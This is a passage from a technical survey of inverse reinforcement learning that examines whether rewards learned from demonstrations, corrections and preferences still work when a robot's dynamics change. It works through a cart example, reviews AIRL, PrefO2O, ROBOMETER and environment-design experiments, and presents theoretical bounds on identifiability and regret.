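Behaviour under a second set of dynamics might reveal parts of the reward that behaviour under the first cannot. On the cart, shaping can add any multiple of (x + u/m)² − x², which is proportional to u² + 2m·xu, without changing the preferred behaviour. This term is a multiple of u² + 2xu at mass 1 and of u² + 4xu at mass 2. The only multiple these share is zero, so a learner with the features x², u² and xu, and perfect knowledge of the person's preferred behaviour at both masses, could recover the true weights up to scale.

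Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) found a general condition for this, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Two experts share a reward but act under different dynamics, P⁰ and P¹. Their rewards depend on state and action, and their policies include some randomness. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

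rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Here E is the matrix that copies each state's potential to all the actions in that state. The columns of E − γP⁰ span the reward terms that shaping can add without changing behaviour under P⁰, and the columns of E − γP¹ do the same for P¹. Each span has |S| dimensions. Both always contain the constant rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change behaviour. The rank condition means that the two spans share nothing else.

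This condition assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-state example to show that it is unreliable when the learner has only demonstrations. One state is good and the other bad. Actions have no effect under the first dynamics, and only one action in one state has an effect under the second. The rank condition holds however small that effect is, as long as it isn't zero. But when the effect is tiny, the opposite of the true reward explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, so a finite set of demonstrations might not rule it out. Under new dynamics that let the robot stay in the good state, this opposite reward encourages it to leave.

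They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with the angle between the two sets of hidden terms. For the cart, this is the angle between two lines in a plane whose axes are the weight on u² and the weight on xu. The hidden term points along (1, 2) at mass 1 and along (1, 2m) at mass m. Slightly noisy demonstrations place the learned weights in a narrow strip around each line. If the lines cross at an angle θ and each strip extends a distance e to either side, a point in both strips can be as far as e/sin(θ/2) from the true weights.

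| Mass of the second cart | Angle between the hidden terms | Largest magnification of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1° | 54 |
| 2 | 12.5° | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 18.4° | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 36.9° | 3.2 |

The exact angles depend on how the features are scaled. A second cart that is 10% heavier satisfies the rank condition but would help little if the demonstrations were noisy.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound of this form for finite numbers of states and actions. If each expert's regret under the learned reward is at most ε̂, then retraining under any dynamics at all gives a regret under the true reward of at most

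ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

Here θ₂ is the second-smallest angle between the sets of hidden terms (the smallest is always zero, because of the constants). The numbers η and σ depend on the problem and on how random the experts' policies are. For the most common model of that randomness, the bound contains the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this factor alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. The theorem shows what makes a second machine informative, but its bound is too loose for an engineer to use in deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

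Their simulations agree with the theory on the main point. Two experts crossed a grid, each in a different wind, and the two winds blew at right angles. When these training winds were stronger, and so differed more in their effects, the learned reward transferred better to a third wind direction and to a windless grid where the actions had swapped meanings.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, with a single expert, the regret is small if the new dynamics are close to the old ones and the learner has explained the expert well. Skalse and Abate find no guarantee for even the smallest change, but the results are compatible because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large rewards can be and let them depend only on the state and action. Their bound on the regret grows with the square of the greatest distance between two allowed rewards. The result offers some reassurance about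 small changes, such as a slightly worn joint, but much less about large ones, such as a robot arm picking up a load as heavy as itself.

### Limited data from one machine and another

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the designer knows the average reward of some reference policy in every state. In their medical simulation, that policy is to give no treatment. This assumption picks out one reward from all those that explain the expert's behaviour. They then ask how much limited data can degrade the result. The learner has demonstrations from the source environment. From the target environment, it has records of what followed each action, but no information about what the expert would have done.

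The reference must be chosen carefully because some steps don't distinguish the person's reward from the entangled one. Leaving the cart alone is a natural choice, but both rewards for that step are −x², since shaping has no effect when the cart's potential doesn't change. Knowing how the person scores a push straight to the origin would help, because the true reward for that step is −2x² and the entangled one is −0.382x². Hao and colleagues require a discount factor below 1, in which case the unmoved cart does give some information. At 0.99, though, only 1% of the potential would show up in the reward, so a small error in the reference reward could cause large errors in all the others.

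If the reward is learned first and then used for planning in the target environment, any error in fitting the source data carries over into the target reward. Hao and colleagues solve both problems jointly and prove that small errors in fitting the source then cancel, to a first approximation, though errors from having too little data about either environment's dynamics do not. Their bound on regret falls with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from both environments.

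They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 expert episodes from the source and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the target. At the lowest randomness setting, the joint method cut the average squared error in the estimated values of target states from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method had almost four times the reward error, 18.6 against 4.8, and the same regret. Most of its extra error came from the no-treatment baseline, which affects every recovered reward. The error in a learned reward was a poor guide to the behaviour it produced, as in Jin and colleagues' pendulum experiment with corrections.

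### What corrections add

A correction compares two motions, so it might reveal things that optimal behaviour doesn't. Suppose a person could rank all gambles over trajectories from the same starting state, for example a mediocre motion for certain against an even chance of a good one or a bad one. Skalse and Abate, building partly on Skalse and colleagues' *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2023), prove that these rankings determine the reward up to scale and potential shaping. This shaping is harmless because it uses the actual next state, so the reward would carry over to any dynamics with the same discount factor. Reward can no longer be moved between the outcomes of an action without changing the rankings, because the person can compare two trajectories with the same actions but different outcomes.

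Real corrections provide far less information than this. The gambles have to include trajectories that no single machine can produce, such as one in which a cart of mass 1 moves four units after a push of one. A person who corrects a real cart sees only motions in which x′ equals x + u. If the planned and corrected motions also share their start and end, as they do when someone adjusts an arm on its way to a fixed goal, the shaping cancels when the two are compared.

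Comparing motions that end in different places could reveal more. Suppose the person compares leaving the cart at x = 1 for one step with pushing it to the origin. The true reward is higher for leaving it, and the entangled reward is higher for pushing it. If the person prefers leaving it, that rules out the entangled reward without changing the mass.

But most people would probably prefer the push, because it leaves the cart where they want it and no more cost will follow. They would be judging the step together with its consequences. A learner that treats the answer as a judgement of the step alone will then move towards the entangled reward. This is the mistake that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes. Whether short comparisons help or harm depends on whether the person is judging the step alone or including its consequences, and the learner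 can't observe that directly.

### A short list of features

Methods that learn from corrections usually rely on something else to reduce the ambiguity, namely a short list of features. With only x² and u² on the list, the learner can't represent the hidden term u² + 2xu, and the taught rule then determines the weights. Suppose the cost is wx² + u² and the taught rule is u = −kx. The steps from the worked example give

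k = mP/(m² + P) and P = w + m²P/(m² + P),

and eliminating P leaves

w = k²m/(m − k).

With k = 0.618 and m = 1, w is 1, so one observed rule is enough. Villin and colleagues describe the general case for demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Data from one set of dynamics then can't rule out two kinds of change to the weights, those that amount to shaping and those that affect only states the robot can't reach. If the features can't combine to form a shaping term, only the second kind remains.

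Skalse and Abate confirm that restricting the possible rewards can reduce ambiguity and never increases it, but they add that the restriction is useful only if the true reward satisfies it. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action is too weak, because such rewards can still differ by shaping that uses the average next state under the training dynamics. The entangled reward is an example. The feature list has to exclude terms like xu but include everything the person cares about, because corrections about a missing feature can distort the weights on the other features, as they did in Bobu and colleagues' cup example.

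### Assuming the wrong mass

Calculating w also requires knowing the cart's mass during teaching. Suppose the cart has mass 1 but the learner's model uses mass 2. The person's rule is still u = −0.618x, but the formula now gives w = 0.382 × 2/1.382 = 0.553, about half the weight the person actually puts on position. The estimate is too low because the same pushes would be gentle for a cart of mass 2.

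| Mass the learner assumes | Inferred weight on x² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | no positive weight fits |
| 0.7 | 3.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.553 |

A robot that plans for mass 2 with a weight of 0.553 arrives at u = −0.618x, exactly what the person wants, because its errors in the mass and the weight cancel. Nothing therefore looks wrong during teaching. If an engineer later corrects the mass to 1 but leaves the reward unchanged, the robot's behaviour gets worse. It switches to u = −0.517x, which raises its true cost by 2%.

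An assumed mass that is too low is easier to detect. The best rule for a cost of this form never pushes the cart past the origin, so k must be smaller than m. If the learner assumes a mass of 0.5, no positive weight explains a push of 0.618x. Someone can look for the cause if the learner reports this misfit, but a learner that just takes the closest fit will choose an enormous weight on position.

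Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models of a demonstrator is robust to errors in the assumed dynamics or discount factor. However small the error in either, the learned reward can be at least half the maximum distance from the true one. The effect in the cart example is much smaller than this worst case. A 10% error in the mass changes the weight by 13% or 22%, depending on the direction. Even with the weight of 0.553, the robot loses less than 5% at any later mass, as long as it plans with the correct mass from then on. This is again because the list of features is short, so the error can affect only a single weight.

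Viano and colleagues studied this kind of mismatch in 2021 and proposed a learning algorithm intended to be more robust to it. Among the methods for learning from corrections, Jin and colleagues' directional method is vulnerable because a wrong mass in its dynamics model would put the permanent cuts in the wrong places. SOAP avoids this error because it needs no model of the dynamics.

### A preference that changes with the machine

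All of these theorems assume that the same reward applies before and after the change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give both of their experts one reward, and Hao and colleagues do the same for their two environments. But a person's trade-offs might change with the robot's situation. Someone might accept more effort from a robot that is carrying a heavy load, or become more cautious because a collision would do more damage. A reward that is exactly right for one load would then be wrong for another, and better methods for learning from the first load wouldn't help.

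Some of these changes may be stable preferences that the designer has described with the wrong feature. Perhaps the person with the cart dislikes fast movement rather than hard pushing, and their real cost is x² + (u/m)². At mass 1 the two costs are identical for every position and every push, so no correction, comparison or demonstration with that cart could distinguish them. Both also have just two features, one for position and one for what looks like effort.

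At mass 0.25, a robot that has learned to avoid force follows u = −0.236x. This gentle push moves the light cart 94% of the way to the origin in one step, which someone who dislikes fast movement would object to. By their standard, the cost is 17% above the minimum. If they corrected the robot, a learner that can represent the reward only in terms of x² and u² would infer that force matters 16 times as much to them as before, although their preference hasn't changed.

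## Experiments with changed bodies and surroundings

In theory, a learned reward should still work when the dynamics change if both it and the true reward depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues tested this in simulation with AIRL, the adversarial method that Szot and colleagues later used for comparison. The feedback consisted of demonstrations from a policy that the researchers had trained on the true reward.

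### A moved wall and a disabled ant

AIRL's classifier, which tries to tell the teacher's steps from the learner's, gives each step a score that combines two functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping. They can hold the information about the taught dynamics that the classifier needs to recognise the teacher's steps, so g doesn't have to. After teaching, the robot discards h and retrains on g alone. If g can also depend on the action, it can contain its own shaping, as the cart's entangled reward does, and that shaping remains after the robot discards h.

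The first test used small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, in which only one state earned a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned something close to the advantage function. Fu and colleagues then changed the transition probabilities and computed new policies from each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy from the state-action reward did little better than choosing actions at random.

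In the second test, a point had to get round a wall to reach a goal. The way round was on the left during teaching and on the right afterwards. Only policies retrained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked, and a policy carried over from the first maze also headed that way.

The third test changed the robot's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards with its body turned sideways, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two front legs. After retraining on the state-only reward, the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. The table gives true-reward scores averaged over five runs. GAN-GCL is an older adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

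| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy retrained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Policy retrained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Policy retrained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from the intact ant | −58.8 |

The copied policy came from an imitation method that had done almost as well as the teacher on the intact ant, but it did not move the disabled ant forwards at all. A policy trained on AIRL's reward scored about halfway between the copied policy and one trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in their transfer tests as optimal or near-optimal, which fits the random worlds better than the ant. The GAN-GCL results are weak evidence about state-only rewards because that method did badly even on the original tasks.

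Limiting the reward to the state lowered performance even when the body and surroundings stayed the same. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL's own policy scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. HalfCheetah's true reward penalises effort, which a state-only reward can't represent, though this may not explain the whole drop.

### Trying to repeat the ant result

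*oIRL* (2020) extended AIRL with a hierarchy of rewards and longer-lasting actions, and reported successful transfer in complex tasks. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) used the same maze and ant, again with demonstrations from a trained program. It mainly changed the learning algorithm, to soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and so needs less practice. The retrained policy reached the goal in the maze, but the results varied widely between runs. The policy matched the demonstrator on the intact ant, but retraining on the disabled ant failed.

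Arnob suspects that the ant's leg proportions happened to favour the original result, but both studies used the same body, so its proportions alone can't explain the difference. Arnob also trained soft actor-critic directly on the true reward. The disabled ant then scored 1,089 on average, so the body could evidently move well and the algorithm could learn to control it.

The fault may therefore lie in the learned reward or in the policy from which retraining began. Arnob started with the policy trained on the intact ant and notes that such a policy tries few new actions. That is a serious handicap because a command to a disabled joint produced only about 1/150 of the usual torque and the ant needed a completely different gait. In Szot and colleagues' arm task, further training could ruin AIRL's old policy even when a new policy did well on the same reward. Retraining the disabled ant from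 scratch would help show which explanation is right.

Two changes made the maze results more consistent: building the policy from eight smaller networks, and starting each episode somewhere along an expert's path. It is unclear whether this expert had learned in the old maze or the new one. If it was the new one, the starting points revealed part of the route, so the improvement is weaker evidence that the learned reward transfers. Neither change made the ant experiment succeed.

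Zhang and colleagues list Arnob's study and two from 2022 as cases in which AIRL transferred poorly. They blame variance in the learning algorithm, and recommend learning the reward with a method that uses only the current policy's attempts, then retraining with soft actor-critic. By this account, Arnob chose a suitable algorithm for retraining but not for learning the reward.

Their mathematical argument has a gap, but the ant scores fit their advice about retraining. With Fu and colleagues' algorithm, the disabled ant scored 130.3 when trained on the learned reward and 315.5 when trained on the true reward. With soft actor-critic, it scored 1,089 on the true reward. If the two studies scored the ant in the same way, 315.5 was far below what it could achieve, so the difference between 130.3 and 315.5 understates the regret of the policy trained on the learned reward. That difference only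 shows how the two rewards compared under one algorithm.

### Carrying preferences from one robot to another

AIRL needs demonstrations of each task to learn its reward. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses people's preferences about source tasks to teach a robot a new one. Graduate students and staff compared 100 pairs of motions for each source task, and nobody gave feedback on the new task.

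The method converts each motion into a short list of numbers, with a separate input layer for each task because different robots have different states and actions. It represents a comparison between two motions as the difference between their lists. As the robot practises the new task, the method matches pairs of its attempts with pairs that people have judged, and takes a weighted vote of those judgements. If 80% of the weight favours the first attempt, the method labels that attempt as preferred with a confidence of 0.8. It lowers the confidence if the pair looks unlike the source data. The method then uses these labels to update the reward while the policy trains.

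In the same-body tests, the source tasks and the new task came from the same simulated benchmark. The robot might learn to open a door from comparisons about closing a drawer, pressing a button and closing a window. In the cross-body tests, the comparisons came from another benchmark with a different robot. Performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the body changed, while the rival methods for transferring preferences did much worse.

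The change of body may not account for all of this drop, because the simulator and the source tasks changed too. For example, a robot learning to open a door had comparisons from two source tasks, stacking and pick-and-place, instead of three. A cleaner test would replace only the arm.

It is also unclear how much the reward first learned from people's comparisons contributed to the success, since the robot kept changing it. In one variation, Wang and colleagues discarded that reward and kept only the borrowed judgements. The policy learned more slowly at first but later caught up on several tasks. This test used a single body, but it suggests that the transferred reward mainly sped up early learning. That would also help to explain why the full method sometimes beat training on the true reward, as SOAP's learned rewards did on the cart-pole.

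The learned preferences agreed most closely with how far the hand had moved towards the object, less with how direct its path was, and least with how smooth the motion was. These qualities mean much the same thing on any arm. Preferences about force or effort, which depend more on the body, would be a harder test of transfer.

Wang and colleagues also ran their policies on a real Kinova arm. It succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at placing an object in a container, compared with 2 and 1 for a rival method. They had trained the policies in simulation while varying mass, friction and joint damping, and did not retrain them on the arm using the learned reward. These results therefore show that a policy can tolerate new physics, but they don't test whether the learned reward transfers.

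### One reward model for many robots

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of body. Given a video and a written instruction, the model estimates how much of the task is complete at each frame. Much of its training data consists of demonstrations, often by people operating a robot remotely. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t counts as t/T complete. A program also generated comparisons by pairing successes with failures, the right task with a wrong one, and ordinary videos with partly reversed ones. The researchers collected no new preferences or corrections from people.

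The model was tested on 976 new recordings from three universities, covering six kinds of body, including human hands. Three of the six were absent from the training data. On successful attempts, the estimated progress had an average correlation of 0.94 with the time elapsed, about the same as on held-out recordings from familiar sources. The model's ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at a task was scored from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, and the average score was 0.64. Without ties, this would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order.

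An unfamiliar robot body made little difference to the ranking scores overall. The scores averaged 0.65 on robots that appear in the training data (0.63 and 0.57 on two sets of Franka recordings and 0.75 on an xArm) and 0.64 on robots that do not (0.48 on the Koch, 0.57 on the Trossen and 0.87 on the SO-101). The comparison is rough, though, and differences in the tasks each robot performed may explain much of the spread.

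Including failed attempts in the training data mattered more. A version trained only to estimate progress on successful demonstrations had a ranking score of 0.31 on the new recordings, less than half the full model's score. Its correlation with elapsed time was 0.93, almost as high as the full model's, so a test on successful videos alone would not have revealed the difference.

The new arms had different physics, but the model only judged videos of them, so differences in mass or friction mattered only if they changed what the camera could see. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no direct access to contact forces or the stability of a grip. Two arms that make the same motion with different loads receive the same reward, however hard their motors work. The reward is therefore less likely to become entangled with the dynamics, but it can't represent a person's dislike of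 effort. The labels may still partly reflect the original dynamics, because a stage that took the demonstrators longer counts as a larger share of the task.

Liang and colleagues also trained policies on these rewards. On the unfamiliar SO-101 arm, the success rate averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative across two tasks. The robot learned from a fixed set of good and poor recordings, so it had little chance to seek out states that the reward model overvalued. In a more demanding test, a Franka arm learned by practising, and its success rate at moving a bowl rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. But the reward model had already been trained on data from Franka arms, and the robot was adjusting an existing policy rather than starting from scratch.

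### Teaching the next state instead of a reward

A robot can also cope with changed dynamics without learning a reward. In the Delft master's thesis *Learning Task Space Policies from Demonstration*, Suresh Kumar (2021) teaches the robot a policy that chooses the next state, while a separate model computes the action needed to reach it. If the dynamics change, the robot relearns the model and keeps the policy.

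The thesis includes a version that learns from corrections. When the teacher signals that part of the state should increase or decrease, the robot computes a desired next state by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. It then uses its model f to choose the action a that minimises

‖f(s, a) − s_desired‖,

the distance between the predicted state and the desired one. The policy learns to produce the desired state for itself.

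In the main experiments, a program gave the corrections at a rate based on trials with non-experts. Suresh Kumar halved and doubled the cart's mass, the pole's mass and length, and the force on the cart, one at a time, and also reversed the force. Other tests altered a pendulum, a two-link arm and a simulated lunar lander. Suresh Kumar concludes that the policies worked under several conditions in which the teacher had never given corrections.

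For the one-dimensional cart from the worked example, this approach preserves the motion. At mass 1, the taught rule moves the cart from x to 0.382x. To produce the same motion at mass m, the robot must push with −0.618mx, and the total cost from x = 1 is (1 + 0.382m²)/0.854. The table compares this approach with copying the pushes.

| Mass | Lowest possible cost | Cost of copying the pushes | Cost of copying the next states |
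|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.531 | 4.847 (7% more) | 8.326 (84% more) |
| 2 | 2.562 | 2.645 (3% more) | 2.960 (16% more) |
| 1 (taught) | 1.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 |
| 0.5 | 1.207 | 1.464 (21% more) | 1.283 (6% more) |
| 0.25 | 1.059 | grows without limit | 1.199 (13% more) |

Copying the next states brings the cart to the origin at every mass, including the one at which copying the pushes fails completely. But it moves a heavy cart at the pace that suited a light one, whereas a robot with the true reward would slow down. As a result, the effort grows with the square of the mass.

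Whether the cart should slow down depends on the person's preferences. If the person dislikes fast movement but doesn't mind hard pushing, their reward depends only on the cart's position and how far it moves. The best next position is then 0.382x at every mass, so copying the next states loses no reward.

Sometimes the robot can't reach the desired state. Suppose the motor can't push harder than 0.618 and the cart has mass 4. From x = 1, the cart can move only as far as 0.845 in one step, but the policy's desired position is 0.382. The robot chooses the reachable state nearest to the desired one, which works here because every step towards the desired position is also a step towards the goal.

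In Fu and colleagues' maze, the same rule would probably fail. A policy trained to go round the left of the wall would keep targeting positions on the old path. Once the wall blocked that path, the nearest reachable position could be against the wall, and the robot would stay there. A reward for reaching the goal would still be correct, and retraining with it could produce a policy that goes round the right. The disabled ant has a similar problem, since the leg positions it can reach that are closest to its old ones might not move it forwards.

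What counts as "nearest" also depends on how the designer scales the state variables. On a cart-pole, the robot may have to choose between an error in the cart's position and an error in the pole's angle, and the distance formula sets how much each counts. These scaling factors work somewhat like reward weights, but the designer chooses them instead of inferring them from the corrections.

A well-chosen state can avoid some of these difficulties. In Celemin and Kober's camera task, a policy that specified the arm's next joint angles would have output positions the arm could not reach after two joints locked. If the policy instead specified where the object should appear next in the image, it could still have worked, as long as the remaining joints could move the camera to produce that view.

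## Teaching under several dynamics

In most of these experiments, the robot learned under one set of dynamics and encountered another only afterwards. But someone who can hang a weight on a robot arm for a test can also hang it there during teaching. This can help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that the reward can be identified up to a constant from sufficiently different environments. The teacher has to decide which dynamics to use and how much teaching to do under each.

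### Mistakes in a series of tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a robot that does a series of tasks for the same person. One part of the reward belongs to the task, such as parking a car. The other part belongs to the person, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and stays the same from task to task. The starting states and dynamics can change, and the robot knows them as well as the task's part of the reward.

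If the robot can design the tasks, it can learn the person's part quickly. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth zero. The robot adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and watches what the person does. If the person stays, the state's own reward plus that amount is at least zero. Each demonstration halves the possible range for every state at once, so seven demonstrations are enough to locate rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gets a similar result by changing only the dynamics. But no real robot can jump from any state to a reference state, so this mainly shows how much a robot could learn if it could choose tasks freely.

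When the tasks come from outside, the robot proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the regret exceeds some tolerance ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and acts on its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, much as a correction does in Jin and colleagues' directional method. With d weights, the number of mistakes is at most

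2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

which is about 100 for three weights and a tolerance of 0.1, in the paper's units. This limit holds for any sequence of tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot learns the reward. If every task is the same, the robot can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake.

In one version, which comes close to learning from corrections, the person watches the robot and takes over from the state in which it chose a clearly worse action. Starting again from the beginning would be less useful because the person might never reach that state. Single runs are noisy, so the robot averages a batch of these interventions before each cut. The person has to judge each action by its long-run consequences under the current dynamics, which may be difficult with an unfamiliar load.

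### Choosing the environment where the reward does worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot choose from the environments that a designer can build. The robot keeps a range of rewards that fit the demonstrations so far. For each environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret across those rewards. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this lowest average regret is highest.

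In one test, an expert walked through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Repeated demonstrations in the same maze showed only the nearest goal. The robot found all three goals in three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, by adding obstacles that blocked the goals it already knew. Random obstacles were much less effective. In a second layout, they revealed only one goal after three mazes and had not revealed all three after eight. Variety during teaching therefore helps only if it changes what the expert does.

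The researchers also changed the bodies and gravity of simulated robots and the walls of a larger maze. They extended AIRL, the adversarial method from the ant experiment, so that each environment had its own shaping term but all shared one state-only reward. Every method received 50 demonstrations from trained programs. The table gives average scores in ten new environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert trained in that environment scores 100.

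| What the robot learned | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | −86 |
| Reward from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 | −95 |
| Reward from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 | −97 |
| Policy cloned in one environment | 22 | 27 | −14 | 130 | 69 |

Rewards learned from several environments usually did better than rewards learned from one, but choosing the environments deliberately was clearly better than choosing them at random only in the maze and on Swimmer. On Swimmer and Ant, a cloned policy did better than any learned reward. AIRL is known to fail on the standard Ant, so the learning method is probably at fault on Ant. The cloned policy scored 130 on Swimmer, which means it beat experts trained in the new environments, so those experts can't have been optimal.

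When trained in a single maze, AIRL learned to reward the order in which the expert always collected the three targets. If a wall had blocked the first target, this reward would have penalised the robot for collecting the others. More demonstrations in the same maze brought no significant improvement.

### Measuring what a set of dynamics can reveal

Villin and colleagues replace the search for the worst environment with a measure of what each set of dynamics can reveal. Let V(θ) be the highest total reward achievable under given dynamics when the reward weights are θ. The second derivatives of V form a matrix H, and the curvature in a direction v is vᵀHv. High curvature means that a small change of the weights in that direction changes the best behaviour considerably, so a few demonstrations can locate the weights. With zero curvature, the behaviour stays the same and demonstrations reveal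 nothing, however many there are. (Their V also includes a term for the teacher's randomness, whose level they assume the robot knows.)

The cart from the worked example shows what this measure depends on. Suppose the robot's learned cost is

x² + u² + t(u² + 2xu),

where t is 0 for the person's own cost and 1.618 for the entangled one. For a cart of mass m,

u² + 2xu = (1 − 1/m)u² + (1/m)(u² + 2m·xu).

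The last bracket is potential shaping for that mass, so it doesn't affect the best rule. The robot therefore acts as if effort had the weight r = 1 + t(1 − 1/m). At mass 1 this is always 1, whatever t is. Apart from a part that is proportional to t and has no curvature, the lowest cost from x = 1 is (1 + √(1 + 4rm²))/2. Differentiating twice with respect to t gives a curvature of size

2m²(m − 1)² / (1 + 4rm²)^(3/2).

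| Mass | Curvature at the true cost (t = 0) | Curvature at a wrong guess (t = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.180 |

Near the true cost, demonstrations with the heaviest cart give the most information about t. Determining t equally well would take about 67 times as many demonstrations with a cart of mass 1.1 as with a cart of mass 2. Changing t alters the effective weight on effort most for the lightest cart, but that cart's best push hardly depends on the weight, because a gentle push already takes it most of the way to the origin.

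### The warm-up and the active phase

The table's last column shows why a robot shouldn't rely on curvature too early. With a guess of t = 1.5, the lightest cart seems about nine times as informative as the heaviest, but near the true value it is only an eleventh as informative. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, in which the robot asks for demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn. Their guarantee requires the warm-up to continue until enough curvature has accumulated in every direction that any of the dynamics can reveal. How long that takes depends on the true reward, which the robot doesn't know, so in the experiments they used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up.

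In the active phase, the robot adds up the curvature matrices for all the demonstrations so far. Call the sum H_total. For each set of dynamics P, it calculates

g(P) = the largest value of (vᵀH_P v)/(vᵀH_total v) over all directions v that the available dynamics can reveal.

This ratio is high if P would reveal a lot about some combination of weights for which the robot has little evidence. The next demonstration takes place under the dynamics with the highest ratio. (The main experiments used a related score that takes all directions into account and not only the least covered one.)

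After the warm-up, the regret under P is at most g(P) times a measure of the remaining error in the weights. The current reward might therefore do worst under the dynamics from which the robot has the most left to learn. Environment design looks for such dynamics by optimising new policies for every candidate, whereas Villin and colleagues' method reuses policies the robot computed while learning the reward.

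### An error that more data can't remove

For any new dynamics P, Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the regret with two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

d·d*/N + g⊥(P)·B².

N is the total number of demonstrations, d is the number of independent directions that the teaching dynamics reveal, and d* is a related number that also depends on the noise in the demonstrations. The first term halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. The number of available sets of dynamics doesn't affect this term, only the length of the warm-up. The corresponding guarantee for cycling through all the sets gets worse as their number grows.

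In the second term, g⊥(P) is the highest curvature under P in directions that none of the teaching dynamics reveal, and B is the largest size allowed for the weights. More demonstrations under the same dynamics leave this term unchanged. For example, if all the demonstrations use carts of mass 1, they never reveal t, which affects behaviour at every other mass.

A teacher's mistakes add further error. If the demonstrations are optimal for a slightly different reward, the bound increases in proportion to the teacher's regret, and more demonstrations don't reduce this increase either.

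### Random problems and a surprising loss to cloning

The experiments used demonstrations from simulated experts in problems small enough to list every state. In the first set, each problem had 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available sets of dynamics, and the researchers ran each experiment with 20 random seeds. When all ten sets of dynamics gave the same information about the reward, the choice among them made no difference. When they differed irregularly, the robot did best by choosing actively from the start. Cycling through them ended with about three times as much worst-case regret on the teaching dynamics. The active method mostly chose dynamics that resembled many of the others, plus the one that resembled them least.

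The researchers then tested the learned rewards and policies on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. These were random, a considerable change from the deterministic dynamics used in teaching. The table gives the worst-case regret, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. GAIL trains a policy against a classifier, and RIME learns one policy from demonstrations under several dynamics.

| Method | Taught on uniformly diverse dynamics | Taught on irregularly diverse dynamics |
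|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one set of dynamics | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the uniformly diverse problems, teaching under several dynamics mattered far more than how the robot chose those dynamics. Even RIME, which copies behaviour, did much better than a reward learned under one set of dynamics. The "uniformly diverse" label may be misleading, though, because the researchers aimed for an angle of 45° between the parts of the reward that different dynamics hide, but the average was only about 2°, compared with 33° in the irregular sets.

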